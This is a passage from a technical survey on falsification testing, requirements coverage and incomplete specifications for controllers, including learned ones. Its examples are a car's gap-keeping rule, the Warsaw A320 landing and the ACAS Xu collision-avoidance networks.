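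Under these rules, a trace that comes very close to a violation at one moment can rank below a safer trace as a candidate for falsification, if the first trace has much larger margins the rest of the time. Standard robustness would rank the near-violation first.

Lidén Eddeland and colleagues compared the additive rules with the standard ones in 20 runs of up to 1,000 simulations per requirement. As a baseline, they gave every pass a score of 100, which gives the search no guidance. The table shows how many runs found a violation of four request-response requirements.

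| Requirement | Standard | Additive | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fourth gear with the throttle between 45 and 50, engine speed stays below 3000 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The same, with a limit of 3500 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| After shifting into any gear, the car stays in it for 1 second | 12 | 4 | 13 |
| After a throttle change, the air-fuel ratio stays within 17% of its reference | 7 | 2 | 3 |

At the 3500 limit, the difficult part was reaching a high engine speed while the antecedent held. The antecedent was not rarely triggered, even though it requires the throttle to lie in a narrow band while the car is in fourth gear. Unguided search violated the 3000 version after 10 simulations on average, and every violation requires the antecedent to be true. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues do not credit the improvement to rare antecedents either.

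The additive rules did worse than the standard ones on the other two requirements. In the fuel-control test, the throttle switched back and forth in every simulation, so extra encouragement to trigger the antecedent could help little. On the gear requirement, unguided search did as well as standard robustness. No set of rules was best across all their experiments, and on some requirements random testing matched or beat both kinds of guidance. They recommend that researchers always include the constant score as a baseline.

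### Methods of 2025 and 2026

ForeSee, one of the tools in the recent competitions, handles differences in scale without asking the engineer to declare inputs. According to Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, it uses a tree search to choose a sequence of subformulas, computes numerical scores for those, and treats the rest as true or false. If the sequence includes the antecedent, the search gets a score for triggering it that no other signal can mask.

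This may explain why ForeSee did so much better than uniform random sampling on the fuel-control requirement in the 2026 competition. The 2026 results are not directly comparable with those from 2017. Random sampling sometimes succeeded within 100 simulations in 2017 but never within 1,500 in 2026, so the set-ups probably differ.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a large language model as the search algorithm and give it the formula as text. One transmission requirement is that, if the engine speed stays at or below 3000 for 30 seconds, the car's speed must not exceed 35 in the first 4 seconds. An open model used to inspect the reasoning wrote "To violate, need antecedent true but consequent false." It then looked for a drive with an early burst of speed and a low engine speed. Their main model found a violation in all ten runs, after 3.3 simulations on average, compared with 74.4 for uniform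 random sampling.

A smaller model shows which information helped on this requirement.

| Information in the prompt | Runs with a violation | Average simulations in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Past inputs and their scores | 7 of 10 | 42.6 |
| Also the formula and the names of the signals | 9 of 10 | 33.9 |
| Also output values over time | 10 of 10 | 15.3 |
| Also the moment that set the score | 10 of 10 | 9.7 |

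Showing the model the speeds behind each score helped more than stating the formula. The last row adds much the same information as the diagnostic marks of Ferrère and colleagues, which show an engineer when and where a score arose.

The main model found no violation in any run for two of the four gear requirements, those for first and fourth gear. Each requires the car to stay in a gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute this result to the gear signal, which takes only whole numbers and so keeps the scores at fixed levels such as 0.5.

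That can be only part of the explanation, because the second- and third-gear requirements use the same signal, and the language model violated them in every run, after an average of 1.3 and 2.3 simulations respectively. Uniform random sampling followed the same pattern, violating the second- and third-gear requirements in all ten runs, but the first-gear requirement in only one and the fourth-gear requirement in three. Those four successes took more than 900 simulations on average, while the language model was limited to 100.

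For first gear, a likely cause is that the antecedent rarely occurs, since only 6 of the 2,000 drives that Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos checked for vacuity included a shift into first gear. The language model's knowledge of throttle and brake did not make up for this within its 100 simulations.

FReaK, the strongest tool of the 2025 competition on these requirements, found a violation of the first-gear requirement in all ten runs, after 8.7 simulations on average, and of the fourth-gear requirement after 2.4. It learns a simplified linear model of the system from the simulations, computes which states that model can reach, and solves an optimisation problem to find the trajectory with the lowest robustness. A plateau matters less to this method because the solver optimises over whole trajectories of the learned model and does not rely on small changes in the score between simulations. Of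 the recent methods compared here, it has the best record when random inputs seldom trigger a requirement's antecedent.

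## Measuring how much of the requirements a campaign has exercised

When a campaign finds no violations, an engineer still needs to know which parts of the specification the simulations tested. Requirements coverage measures this. A program derives a list of obligations from each formula, which are situations that the tests should contain, such as "the gap is below 20 metres at some moment". The coverage score is the share of obligations that at least one test met.

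Testers also compute other scores, which can be high when the requirements coverage is low. For example, a learned controller might drive a car through a thousand varied simulations in which the gap to the car ahead never falls below 20 metres.

| Measure | What it counts | Likely score for the thousand drives |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | statements or branches of the program that ran | nearly complete, because an ordinary neural network does the same arithmetic at every step |
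| Neuron coverage | neurons whose output exceeded a chosen level in at least one test | possibly high, if the measurements varied enough |
| Input or state-space coverage | regions of the permitted inputs, or of the system's states, that the tests visited | possibly high for the inputs |
| Requirements coverage | obligations derived from the formulas | low, because no test triggered the requirement |

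Code coverage is an indirect measure even for conventional software. Whalen, Rajan and colleagues (2006), in *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing*, point out that if a program lacks a function, weak tests can run all of its code without revealing the omission. Murugesan, Whalen and colleagues discuss a stricter version, checked coverage, which counts only the statements that contribute to a result the test checks. They consider it insufficient for safety-critical systems because it does not show how much of the check itself the tests exercised.

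Coverage of the input space has the same limitation. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a group at Baidu that steers its driving tests towards scenes that cover more of the map's driving area. A car could visit every street on a map without meeting a yellow light, which would leave the rules for yellow lights untested.

### Three metrics for conditions

Whalen and colleagues defined three metrics of increasing strength for formulas in linear temporal logic:

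- **One test per requirement.** For each formula, at least one test satisfies it.
- **Antecedent coverage.** For each request-response formula, at least one test satisfies it and makes the antecedent true at some moment.
- **Unique-first-cause coverage.** For each comparison in each formula, at least one test satisfies the formula because of that comparison.

The last metric adapts a criterion from avionics software, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Under MC/DC, tests must show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the outcome on its own. Whalen and colleagues extended this to temporal operators with rules that build the obligations from the inside of a formula outwards:

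- For "A or B", one obligation requires A to be true while B is false, and another requires the reverse.
- For "eventually A", A must be false until the moment when the comparison in question makes it true.
- For "always A", A must hold throughout, and at some moment the comparison in question must be what makes it true.

The gap-keeping formula is equivalent to always(0, 20) (gap ≥ 20 or eventually(0, 3) speed < 10). If one keeps its time limits, the rules give two obligations:

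1. At some moment the gap is at least 20 metres and the speed stays at 10 metres per second or more for the next 3 seconds. Only the gap keeps the formula true.
2. At some moment the gap is below 20 metres and the speed falls below 10 within 3 seconds. Only the response keeps the formula true.

For this formula, a suite of passing tests meets both obligations exactly when removing either comparison would make at least one of the tests fail.

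Simulations are finite, so Whalen and colleagues also had to decide how to treat a test that stops early. With the formula "(a or b) until c", for example, a test might end after first a and then b have held, but before c does. Their strict version rejects this test because it doesn't satisfy the formula, while their weaker version accepts it because a longer test might have satisfied it.

### Counting the transitions of an automaton

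A program can also translate a formula into an automaton, which reads a trace sample by sample and moves between a few locations. Coverage is then the share of locations or transitions that the tests used. If we sample every 3 seconds and ignore the 20-second limit, the automaton for the gap-keeping formula has three locations: "no deadline", "deadline running" and "violated".

| From | To | When |
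|---|---|---|
| no deadline | no deadline | the gap is at least 20 or the speed is below 10 |
| no deadline | deadline running | the gap is below 20 and the speed is 10 or more |
| deadline running | no deadline | the speed is below 10 |
| deadline running | violated | the speed is still 10 or more |

A passing trace can take only the first three of these transitions. The metrics give different scores for four drives, all of which pass:

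- **Mild traffic.** This is the earlier invented trace in which the gap never falls below 27 metres.
- **Traffic jam.** The car crawls at 7 metres per second, 15 metres behind the next car.
- **Early braking.** This is the earlier trace in which the car brakes in time. When a sample first shows a gap below 20 metres, the speed is already 8.
- **Last-moment braking.** The car starts at 25 metres per second, 40 metres behind. At 12 seconds the gap is 17 metres and the speed is still 13. At 15 seconds the speed is 9, and it stays below 10 afterwards.

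| Drive | Requirement passed | Antecedent | Unique first cause | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild traffic | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Traffic jam | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Early braking | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Last-moment braking | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

Only the last drive's samples show the car slowing down after the requirement began to apply. In the early-braking drive, the car was already slow at every sample where the gap was small.

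The first three metrics can be ranked by strength, because any test suite that meets a stronger one also meets the weaker ones. Transition coverage does not fit into that ranking. For example, a car that starts 17 metres behind at 13 metres per second, slows to 9 and stays slow takes all three transitions, but it never relies on a large gap, so it misses the first of the two unique-first-cause obligations.

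Scores on an automaton also depend on the sampling rate. With a sample every 0.01 seconds, as in the falsification competition, the "deadline running" location becomes 300 locations, one for each sample left before the deadline. A controller that always slows down within 1 second would never reach about 200 of them, so good driving can lower the score.

### Building a test one step at a time

Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage*, use the automaton to decide what to test next. The engineer first declares which signals are inputs and which are outputs, as in the method of Ferrère and colleagues. The program then works as follows:

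1. Translate the formula into an automaton whose transitions carry conditions on the inputs and outputs.
2. Choose a location that no test has reached.
3. Plan a route to it, treating the task as a game. In each turn the tester chooses the inputs, and the system's response determines the outputs.
4. Follow the route, extending the input signal one sample at a time.
5. If a step fails, delete that transition and plan another route. If the test reaches the location, choose a new one.

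The planning step sorts the automaton's locations into three groups. At a "force" location, the tester has an input that guarantees progress whatever the outputs are. At a "cooperative" location, progress also depends on the outputs. From a "no-hope" location, no sequence of inputs and outputs leads to the target. The game is cooperative because the system's outputs are not chosen to prevent progress. The program chooses a route with as few cooperative steps as possible.

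At a force location, a solver calculates a suitable input without trial and error. At a cooperative location, the program runs particle swarm optimisation, a search in which a group of candidate inputs moves towards the best ones found so far. Each candidate requires one simulation. For the gap-keeping formula, every step that needs a small gap would be cooperative, because the gap depends on the learned controller as well as the lead car.

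In one small example, the formula allows a system to respond to a condition either at once or one step later, and the system under test always responds at once. The tests never reached the locations for a pending response. Bartocci and colleagues conclude that the system implements a stricter formula without the delay. They add that this is evidence rather than proof, because the search may have failed to find an input that reaches those locations. They report the location coverage as 40% in one place and 60% in another. The stricter formula fits the lower figure, which is two of the automaton's five locations.

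A second system violates the same formula. After 133 simulations, the program had reached every location and found two different ways to violate the formula. An ordinary falsification search would have stopped after finding the first.

### The aircraft elevator case study

The larger test used a model of the system that positions an aircraft's elevators, the surfaces that control its pitch. The model has one input, the pilot's command, and 426 internal state variables. The formula requires that, after the command changes sharply and then settles, the elevator's position comes close to the command within a time limit and stays close. The formula's automaton has 241 locations.

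| Method | Simulations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, aiming only for the violation | 32 | violation found |
| Falsification, choosing all 40 input values at once | 12,000 | no violation found |
| Adaptive, aiming for coverage with no limit | 12,986 | 110 of 241 locations (46%) |
| Random inputs | 12,000 | 10 of 241 locations (4%) |

Both searches for a violation used particle swarm optimisation, so the difference between 32 and 12,000 simulations probably comes from building the input step by step. The falsification search had to find 40 numbers at once, guided only by the robustness of the whole trace. Bartocci and colleagues compared their method with only this falsification method, on one requirement, and did not report repeated runs. A tool such as FReaK, which learns a model of the system, might have done much better than their baseline.

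The coverage figure of 46% is harder to interpret. The remaining 131 locations may be unreachable because the elevator never behaves that way, or the search may have missed them. The program's rate of reaching new locations fell quickly. In nine runs of 1,000 simulations each, with different search settings, it reached between 38 and 50 locations, less than half the number it reached after 12,986 simulations. Bartocci and colleagues suggest using the falling rate to decide when to stop. That is a reasonable way to limit the number of simulations, but a low rate does not show that the unreached locations are harmless.

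### Looking for every way to break a traffic law

Sun and colleagues' LawBreaker applies a related idea to driving. It tests Baidu's driving software Apollo in a simulator against Chinese traffic laws expressed in a language based on STL. The formulas describe the road from the driver's position, with conditions such as "the light ahead is yellow", so the same formula works on any map.

The program first lists the different ways to violate each law. A formula such as "always, if a or b holds, then c holds" can be violated in two ways, since either a or b could hold at some moment without c. The rule on yellow lights can also be violated in two ways, because a car that has reached the stop line may hesitate until the light is red, or a car with room to stop may rush through. For each kind of violation it has not yet found, the program keeps the test that came closest, and a genetic algorithm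 combines and alters these tests to produce new ones.

Of the 60 rules that Sun and colleagues considered relevant to a self-driving car, they could express 57 in the language and test 24. The main obstacle to testing more was the simulator, whose maps lacked features such as railway crossings and traffic lights with arrows. Apollo 6.0 violated 14 of the 24 rules and Apollo 5.0 violated 12. A violation came with an accident in 96 tests of version 6.0 and 77 tests of version 5.0. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to a deep-learning model in version 6.0 that makes the car drive more aggressively, whereas conventional code controls version 5.0. They compared whole releases, so other changes may also have contributed.

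The 24 rules can be violated in 82 ways. In runs of 420 tests, the program found between 15 and 27 of them. On average, it found more than random generation did in all six combinations of scenario and software version, but only 0.75 to 4.75 more.

This measure is useful for steering a search, but it cannot support the claim that a controller is safe. Only violations add to the score, so a car that obeyed every law would score 0 of 82, and so would a car that never met a traffic light. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the conditions of the ten unviolated rules arose. One of those rules concerns giving way at junctions without traffic lights, but two of the three search scenarios have traffic lights at the junction and the third involves overtaking slow or stationary vehicles. Apollo may therefore have complied with that rule vacuously.

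### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

The best evidence comes from avionics software rather than learned controllers. Whalen and colleagues studied a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's state with the desired one and issues steering commands. Engineers had already formalised its requirements as 293 formulas. Whalen and colleagues used a model checker to generate a test for each test obligation derived from these formulas, then measured how much of the system's model the tests exercised.

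| Tests generated for | Obligations | States of the model | Transitions of the model | MC/DC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test per requirement | 293 | 37% | 32% | 0.3% |
| Antecedent coverage | 293 | 99% | 90% | 24% |
| Unique-first-cause coverage | 887 | 99% | 99% | 54% |

Most of the formulas require that, if a condition holds, something follows in the next step. The model checker usually satisfied them with a test in which the condition was false, which explains the low scores in the first row.

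The number of faults that the tests find matters more than these percentages. In *Requirements Coverage as an Adequacy Measure for Conformance Testing*, Rajan, Whalen and colleagues (2008) tested their hypothesis that requirements coverage is a better guide than model coverage, and rejected it on three of four systems. But the requirements-based tests found several faults that the other tests missed, and suites that achieved both kinds of coverage found more faults than suites with model coverage alone, so the two measures are better used together.

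Staats, Whalen and colleagues, in *Coverage Metrics for Requirements-Based Testing: Evaluation of Effectiveness*, asked whether test suites that meet a coverage metric detect more faults than random suites of about the same size. They made 600 mutants of each of four industrial avionics systems, where a mutant is a copy with one small deliberate fault. The table shows the average share of mutants that each test suite detected, with the result for random suites of about the same size in brackets.

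| Tests generated for | DWM 1 | DWM 2 | Latctl | Vertmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test per requirement | 77.8% (78.7%) | 0% (1.6%) | 17.1% (49.8%) | 22.4% (26.6%) |
| Antecedent coverage | 78.6% (78.7%) | 0% (1.3%) | 59.0% (62.1%) | 46.9% (42.5%) |
| Unique-first-cause coverage | 88.0% (81.6%) | 5.4% (9.4%) | 85.2% (82.7%) | 81.5% (72.2%) |

Only unique-first-cause coverage beat random testing with any consistency, and it did so on three of the four systems. Staats and colleagues write that random suites always outperformed antecedent coverage, though their figures show an exception for Vertmax. They attribute the weak results to the automatic test generator, which tends to find the simplest test that meets an obligation, often leaving most inputs at their default values. A random test of the same length at least triggers some system behavior.

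The exception, DWM 2, shows how much it matters how a formula is written. Many of its requirements compare a variable with the sum of two separate case distinctions. Merging these into one longer case distinction would keep the meaning the same but create more obligations, and more demanding ones. Staats and colleagues did not rewrite the requirements for the experiment, so the generator produced simple tests that found few faults.

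These systems are mostly discrete logic, and the random tests lasted 2 to 10 steps, so the percentages should not be applied to a neural network steering a car. The main finding probably still applies, because search tools also find shallow ways to trigger a requirement, such as the idling car that triggers the transmission requirement on engine speed.

A high score on a weak metric is therefore poor evidence, but a low score is more informative, because if a requirement's antecedent never became true, the campaign cannot have found a fault in the response.

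### Full coverage of a wrong formula

A campaign can completely cover a wrong or incomplete specification, because a program derives the obligations from the formulas as written. Suppose an engineer means to write "speed < 10" in the gap-keeping formula, in metres per second, but writes "speed < 15". The first of the earlier invented traces, in which the car brakes too late, now passes. It also gets the maximum score on every metric in the table of four drives, because the gap falls below 20 metres at 12 seconds while the speed is 16, and the speed is 13 at the next sample. A car that brakes as required and then collides could also get the maximum score, because no formula refers to collisions.

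The objection does not apply to every wrong formula, since some errors leave an obligation that no test can meet. Take the transmission formula with the misplaced "implies", which passed all three logical checks:

eventually(0, 10) (speed ≥ 80 implies always(0, 30) engine speed ≤ 4500)

Under the rule for "eventually", the limit on engine speed must be what first makes the implication true. But a car that starts from rest makes it true at time zero because its speed is low, so the score stays at one obligation out of two, however many drives the search tries.

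The unit error has a similar effect. If the engineer writes "speed < 36" for a signal in metres per second, the gap condition is tested only if a car stays at or above 36 metres per second, about 130 kilometres per hour, for 3 seconds. Ordinary traffic would not meet that obligation, and an engineer who asks why would probably find the mistake.

In the flight guidance system, 172 of the 887 unique-first-cause obligations were impossible to meet. Whalen and colleagues could explain many of these by design choices that satisfied stronger requirements than the written ones, but they also found several weaknesses in the formulas that nobody had noticed.

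Whalen and colleagues also propose checking for missing requirements by running tests that cover the existing requirements and measuring how much of the model those tests exercise. If much of the model remains unexercised, it may do things that nobody specified, requirements may be missing, or the metric may be too weak. In their own case, many formulas referred to a named condition such as "independent mode" without defining it, so the tests exercised only one of the ways that condition could arise. Adding a requirement that defined independent mode produced 13 more tests.

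This cross-check is much less useful for a learned controller, because a single simulation runs nearly all of the network's code, and an unused neuron does not correspond to a behaviour that an engineer could look up in the requirements.

### What a campaign report should contain

A single percentage for a whole campaign hides too much, since one untested requirement can disappear among twenty that the tests exercised well. The useful unit is the individual requirement. For the four drives above, the entry for the gap-keeping formula could look like this:

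| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Simulations | 4 |
| Violations | 0 |
| Simulations with a gap below 20 metres in the first 20 seconds | 3 |
| Simulations in which the car was still at 10 metres per second or more at such a moment | 1 |
| Smallest response margin when the gap was below 20 metres | 1 metre per second, at 12 seconds in the last-moment drive |
| Smallest gap in the simulation that did not trigger the requirement | 27 metres |
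| Unique-first-cause obligations not met | none |

The entry gives the response margin instead of the robustness, because the robustness of a passing drive can come from the gap alone.

Triggers should be counted by simulation or by separate event, because counting samples exaggerates the evidence. In the traffic jam, the gap stays below 20 metres throughout, so sampling every 0.01 seconds would produce 2,001 triggered samples in the first 20 seconds, all from a single, undemanding situation.

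For simulations that did not trigger a requirement, the report should state whether the inputs were too mild or the controller prevented the antecedent from becoming true. The engineer can find out by replaying some of these simulations with a worse controller. If the campaign uses an automaton, the number of visits to each location and the rate at which the search reached new locations show whether the search was still making progress when it stopped.

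The report should give a reason for each unmet obligation. A satisfiability solver can sometimes show that no signal could meet an obligation, so the formula should be reviewed. For the flight guidance system, a model checker proved that the system could not meet the 172 obligations. A falsification campaign cannot prove this, so its report should list such obligations as "not reached" and give the number of simulations run.

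## Requirements that nobody wrote down

A specification is incomplete if some trace satisfies every formula in it and people would still reject its behaviour. The gap-keeping formula alone is incomplete because it permits collisions. Adding `always(0, 20) gap > 0` to forbid them still leaves the specification incomplete.

### A car that never moves

When all the formulas concern staying out of danger, a controller that does nothing can get the best scores. For example, a controller might leave the car parked 40 metres behind a lead car that drives away at 20 metres per second. The gap only grows, so the collision formula holds with a robustness of 40. The competent driver in the second gap-keeping trace scores 16 on the same formula, because the gap in that trace shrank to 16 metres. On the gap-keeping formula, the parked car scores 20 and the competent driver 2.

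In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) likewise note that a car following another would be safe if it always braked at full strength. They prove only that the cars never collide, and leave other aims, such as accelerating gently and keeping up, to the network's training.

A progress requirement excludes the parked car:

always(0, 20) (gap > 50 implies eventually(0, 5) speed > 15)

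The parked car now scores −15. The condition on the gap is necessary because without it a car would have to cover, for example, 200 metres in 20 seconds even behind a stationary queue. No safe controller could do that, so a campaign would report good controllers as faulty.

A controller can satisfy all three formulas and still drive badly. Suppose the controlled car follows the same lead car, but its speed repeatedly drops from 16 to 8 metres per second over 2 seconds and climbs back over the next 2. Every 5-second stretch contains a moment at 16, so the progress formula holds with a margin of 1. The passengers lurch back and forth, and the car falls another 160 metres behind in 20 seconds. A car that stops 45 metres short of a queue, perhaps in the middle of a junction, never triggers the progress requirement. An engineer could add a formula to rule out each of these behaviours, but such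 formulas exclude only behaviour that somebody has thought of.

### Requirements, machines and the world

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, two software researchers, proposed a scheme that helps to locate such gaps. It relates three descriptions:

- The **requirement** is what people want to be true in the world, such as "the cars do not collide".
- The **assumptions** are what engineers take to be true of the world whatever the machine does, such as "the radar reading is within a metre of the true gap".
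- The **machine specification** is what the machine does with the signals it can read and set, such as "if the radar reading is below 20 metres, brake".

Zave and Jackson call the last of these the specification. It is narrower than a set of STL formulas, which can refer to any signal in the simulation, including those the controller cannot measure.

The assumptions and the machine specification together should entail the requirement. This can go wrong in several ways, and a falsification campaign detects only some of them.

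| What is wrong | Can a campaign find it? |
|---|---|
| Nobody wrote the requirement down. | No, because there is no formula to violate. |
| An assumption is false. | Only if the simulator lets the assumption fail and the formula refers to the true state of the world. |
| The assumptions hold, but the machine specification is too weak. | Yes, if the engineer tests the requirement on the closed loop. |

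### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw (1994) reconstructed the landing second by second in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*.

Besides its wheel brakes, the aircraft had ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings, and thrust reversers on the engines. Both were locked until the aircraft's computers registered that it was on the ground:

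- The spoilers extended only if the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both gears were turning faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deployed only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

The crew had banked the aircraft to the right against a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched down first.

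| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the 2,800-metre runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | The right gear touches down. |
| 4 | 1,113 m | The thrust reverser levers are at full. |
| 9 | 1,525 m | The computers register the left gear. |
| 11 | 1,680 m | The spoilers are fully extended. |
| 14 | 1,900 m | The reversers reach full power. |
| 31 | 2,800 m | The aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots. |

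The braking logic worked as specified, and the aircraft had no technical fault. But the designers had assumed that an aircraft on the runway has either both shock absorbers compressed or its wheels turning fast, and for 9 seconds neither was true. The left gear carried too little weight, and the wheels were sliding on water, probably from the start of the landing roll, which would explain why the wheel-speed condition did not help.

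In STL, whether the landing violates the requirement depends on which signal the engineer puts in the antecedent:

always ((both shock absorbers compressed and reverse selected) implies eventually(0, 6) reversers at full power)

always ((a main gear on the runway and reverse selected) implies eventually(0, 6) reversers at full power)

The landing satisfies the first formula, because the reversers reached full power 5 seconds after the computers registered the left gear. It violates the second, because they reached full power 10 seconds after the crew moved the levers. A simulator tracks whether a wheel touches the runway even if the aircraft's computers do not detect it, so an engineer can write the second formula. The search still needs a simulator that can produce a banked landing on a wet runway.

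The accident also exposed a missing requirement, that the crew be able to override the lock in an emergency. The investigators recommended that the manufacturer study adding an override. This gap is separate from the false assumption, because an override would have helped even with the same sensors.

The official cause was the crew's decisions. They continued the landing with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, touched down too fast and too far along the runway, and did not go around. The commission added that the aircraft's design had limited their use of the brakes. At the deceleration it achieved, the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway. It had covered 413 metres between the crew's call for full reverse and the computers registering the left gear. An override might still not have stopped it in time, because a lightly loaded aircraft brakes poorly.

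### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly (1.5 degrees per second) or strongly (3 degrees per second), or reports "clear of conflict". The prototype looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for certified avionics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Its inputs are the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores each of the five possible outputs, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

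*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that can prove statements about every input in a given range, and applied it to ten properties of these networks. "No answer" means the solver ran out of time.

| Property | Situation | What the network must do | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, much slower intruder | score "clear" at 1,500 or less | 45 | held on 41, no answer on 4 |
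| 2 | the same | not give "clear" the worst score | 36 | held on 1, violated on 35 |
| 3 | intruder close ahead, approaching | not advise "clear" | 42 | held on all |
| 4 | intruder close ahead, moving away more slowly | not advise "clear" | 42 | held on all |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | one narrow range of encounters each | advise one particular output | 1 each | held |
| 7 | large vertical separation | not advise a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
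| 8 | large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | advise "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | violated |

The researchers planned to retrain the network that violated property 8, but they accepted the violations of property 2. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so an earlier turn can still affect the scores when the intruder is far away. Property 2 nevertheless stayed in use as a test. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) treats 34 networks that violate it as faulty and modifies them until they comply. A published list of formulas can thus become the specification by default, even if its writers no longer insist on every formula.

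Property 3 seems closest to the system's purpose, but its ranges make it much weaker than its description suggests. The intruder is approaching from 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's is at least 960. The two aircraft therefore meet in less than a second, during which even a strong turn moves the aircraft little more than 20 feet sideways. If they are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet whatever the network advises. The proof shows that the network does not report "clear" at the last moment, but not that its earlier advice would have prevented the encounter.

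### What happened in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the requirement itself, that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally while at the same altitude. They made the conditions as favourable as possible, with an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, perfect sensors, and an aircraft that follows all advice immediately and exactly. Every encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, outside the system's range.

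Their method works backwards from the collision:

1. Divide all the states in which the aircraft are too close into small cells, about 1.27 million in total.
2. For each cell, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under the advice then in force.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which a network would have given that advice. To make this a finite check, round each state to a grid before running the network.
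4. Repeat until no earlier states are left, which means the cell is unreachable, or until the aircraft are outside the system's range, which means that a collision course exists.
5. Replay each collision course with the original networks and no rounding.

The program found near-collisions under the original networks, usually in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way even though the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range. In another, a fast intruder approaches from behind, and the system turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving away. In a third, lasting 159 seconds, the advice changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, when the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to +180 degrees.

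Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each of two kinds of encounter. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. In all of them, the aircraft's own speed was below 453 feet per second and the intruder's was above 927. Of the ten properties in the table, only properties 6 and 7 apply to any encounters at such speeds. Both restrict when the network may advise a turn, and neither requires one, so the list was incomplete for the speeds at which the simulated near-collisions occurred.

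When the two aircraft started at different altitudes, the random simulations produced only 0.07 near-collisions per batch of 1.5 million, or about seven in 150 million simulations. At least 93 of the 100 batches must have contained none, so a random test campaign the size of one batch would usually have found no violation even with the right requirement.

The turn back into the intruder's path points to another missing requirement. Developers of such systems have often compared the number of near-collisions in many simulated encounters with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. An engineer can exclude these by simulating each encounter twice, with and without the system, and storing both in one trace. For aircraft at the same altitude, the formula is:

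always (separation without the system ≥ 500) implies always (separation with the system ≥ 500)

These results come from networks that imitate an early prototype, so they don't show that any aircraft in service has this fault. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes the standardised versions as far larger than the simplified open-source networks that researchers often study. Bak and Tran did not replay their encounters on the lookup table, so they cannot tell faults in the table from errors the networks introduced. The slow aircraft's collision may well come from the table's limited range. A few collision courses also don't show how often collisions would happen in real traffic.

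If the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the version of the system that rounds its inputs provably never allows a near-collision under the same favourable conditions. The proof took about 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the original networks, which could still fail between grid points.

### Requirements that STL expresses badly

Some requirements are missing because the language makes them awkward to write. STL compares the value of a signal with a threshold at particular times, but a person who objects to the lurching car objects to the shape of its speed curve. An engineer could write:

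always(0, 16) not (speed > 15 and eventually(0, 2) (speed < 9 and eventually(0, 2) speed > 15))

This catches a car that swings between 8 and 16 metres per second but misses one that swings just as much between 18 and 26, because the second car never drops below 9.

*On the Time and Frequency Domain Representations of Signals for CPS Specification* (Mandrioli, Yadav and Bianculli, 2026) proposes a language called Signal-Spectrum Temporal Logic (S2TL) for such cases. S2TL applies the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into sine waves of different frequencies, to a short window that slides along the signal, so a formula can state which frequencies may be strong and when. For the car, a requirement could be that no component of the speed between 0.2 and 2 cycles per second has an amplitude above 1 metre per second. Both lurching cars violate it, since their speed repeats every 4 seconds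 with a main component of about 3.2 metres per second. The window must be long enough to separate the relevant frequencies, and a window of 1 second cannot separate frequencies that differ by less than 1 cycle per second.

S2TL can also compare signals frequency by frequency. A limit on overshoot, for example, becomes a limit on how much the system may amplify any component of the signal it is supposed to follow. The usual STL formulas for overshoot, rise time and settling time have a sudden step in the desired value as their antecedent. Many test generators join their control points with straight lines, which produce ramps instead of steps, so these formulas pass vacuously. Mandrioli and colleagues found that their frequency-based versions also apply to such ramps. On traces where both kinds of formula apply, they captured the intended requirements about equally well. The frequency-based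 versions tolerated offsets and high-frequency noise much better, but did no better with white noise.

Formulas in signal first-order logic can refer to "some value" or "some time" without fixing it in advance. In *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) give the example of a signal that, after a disturbance, must enter a band of ±0.5 around some constant value within 10 time units and stay there for 8 units. The requirement does not specify the constant, but an STL formula would have to.

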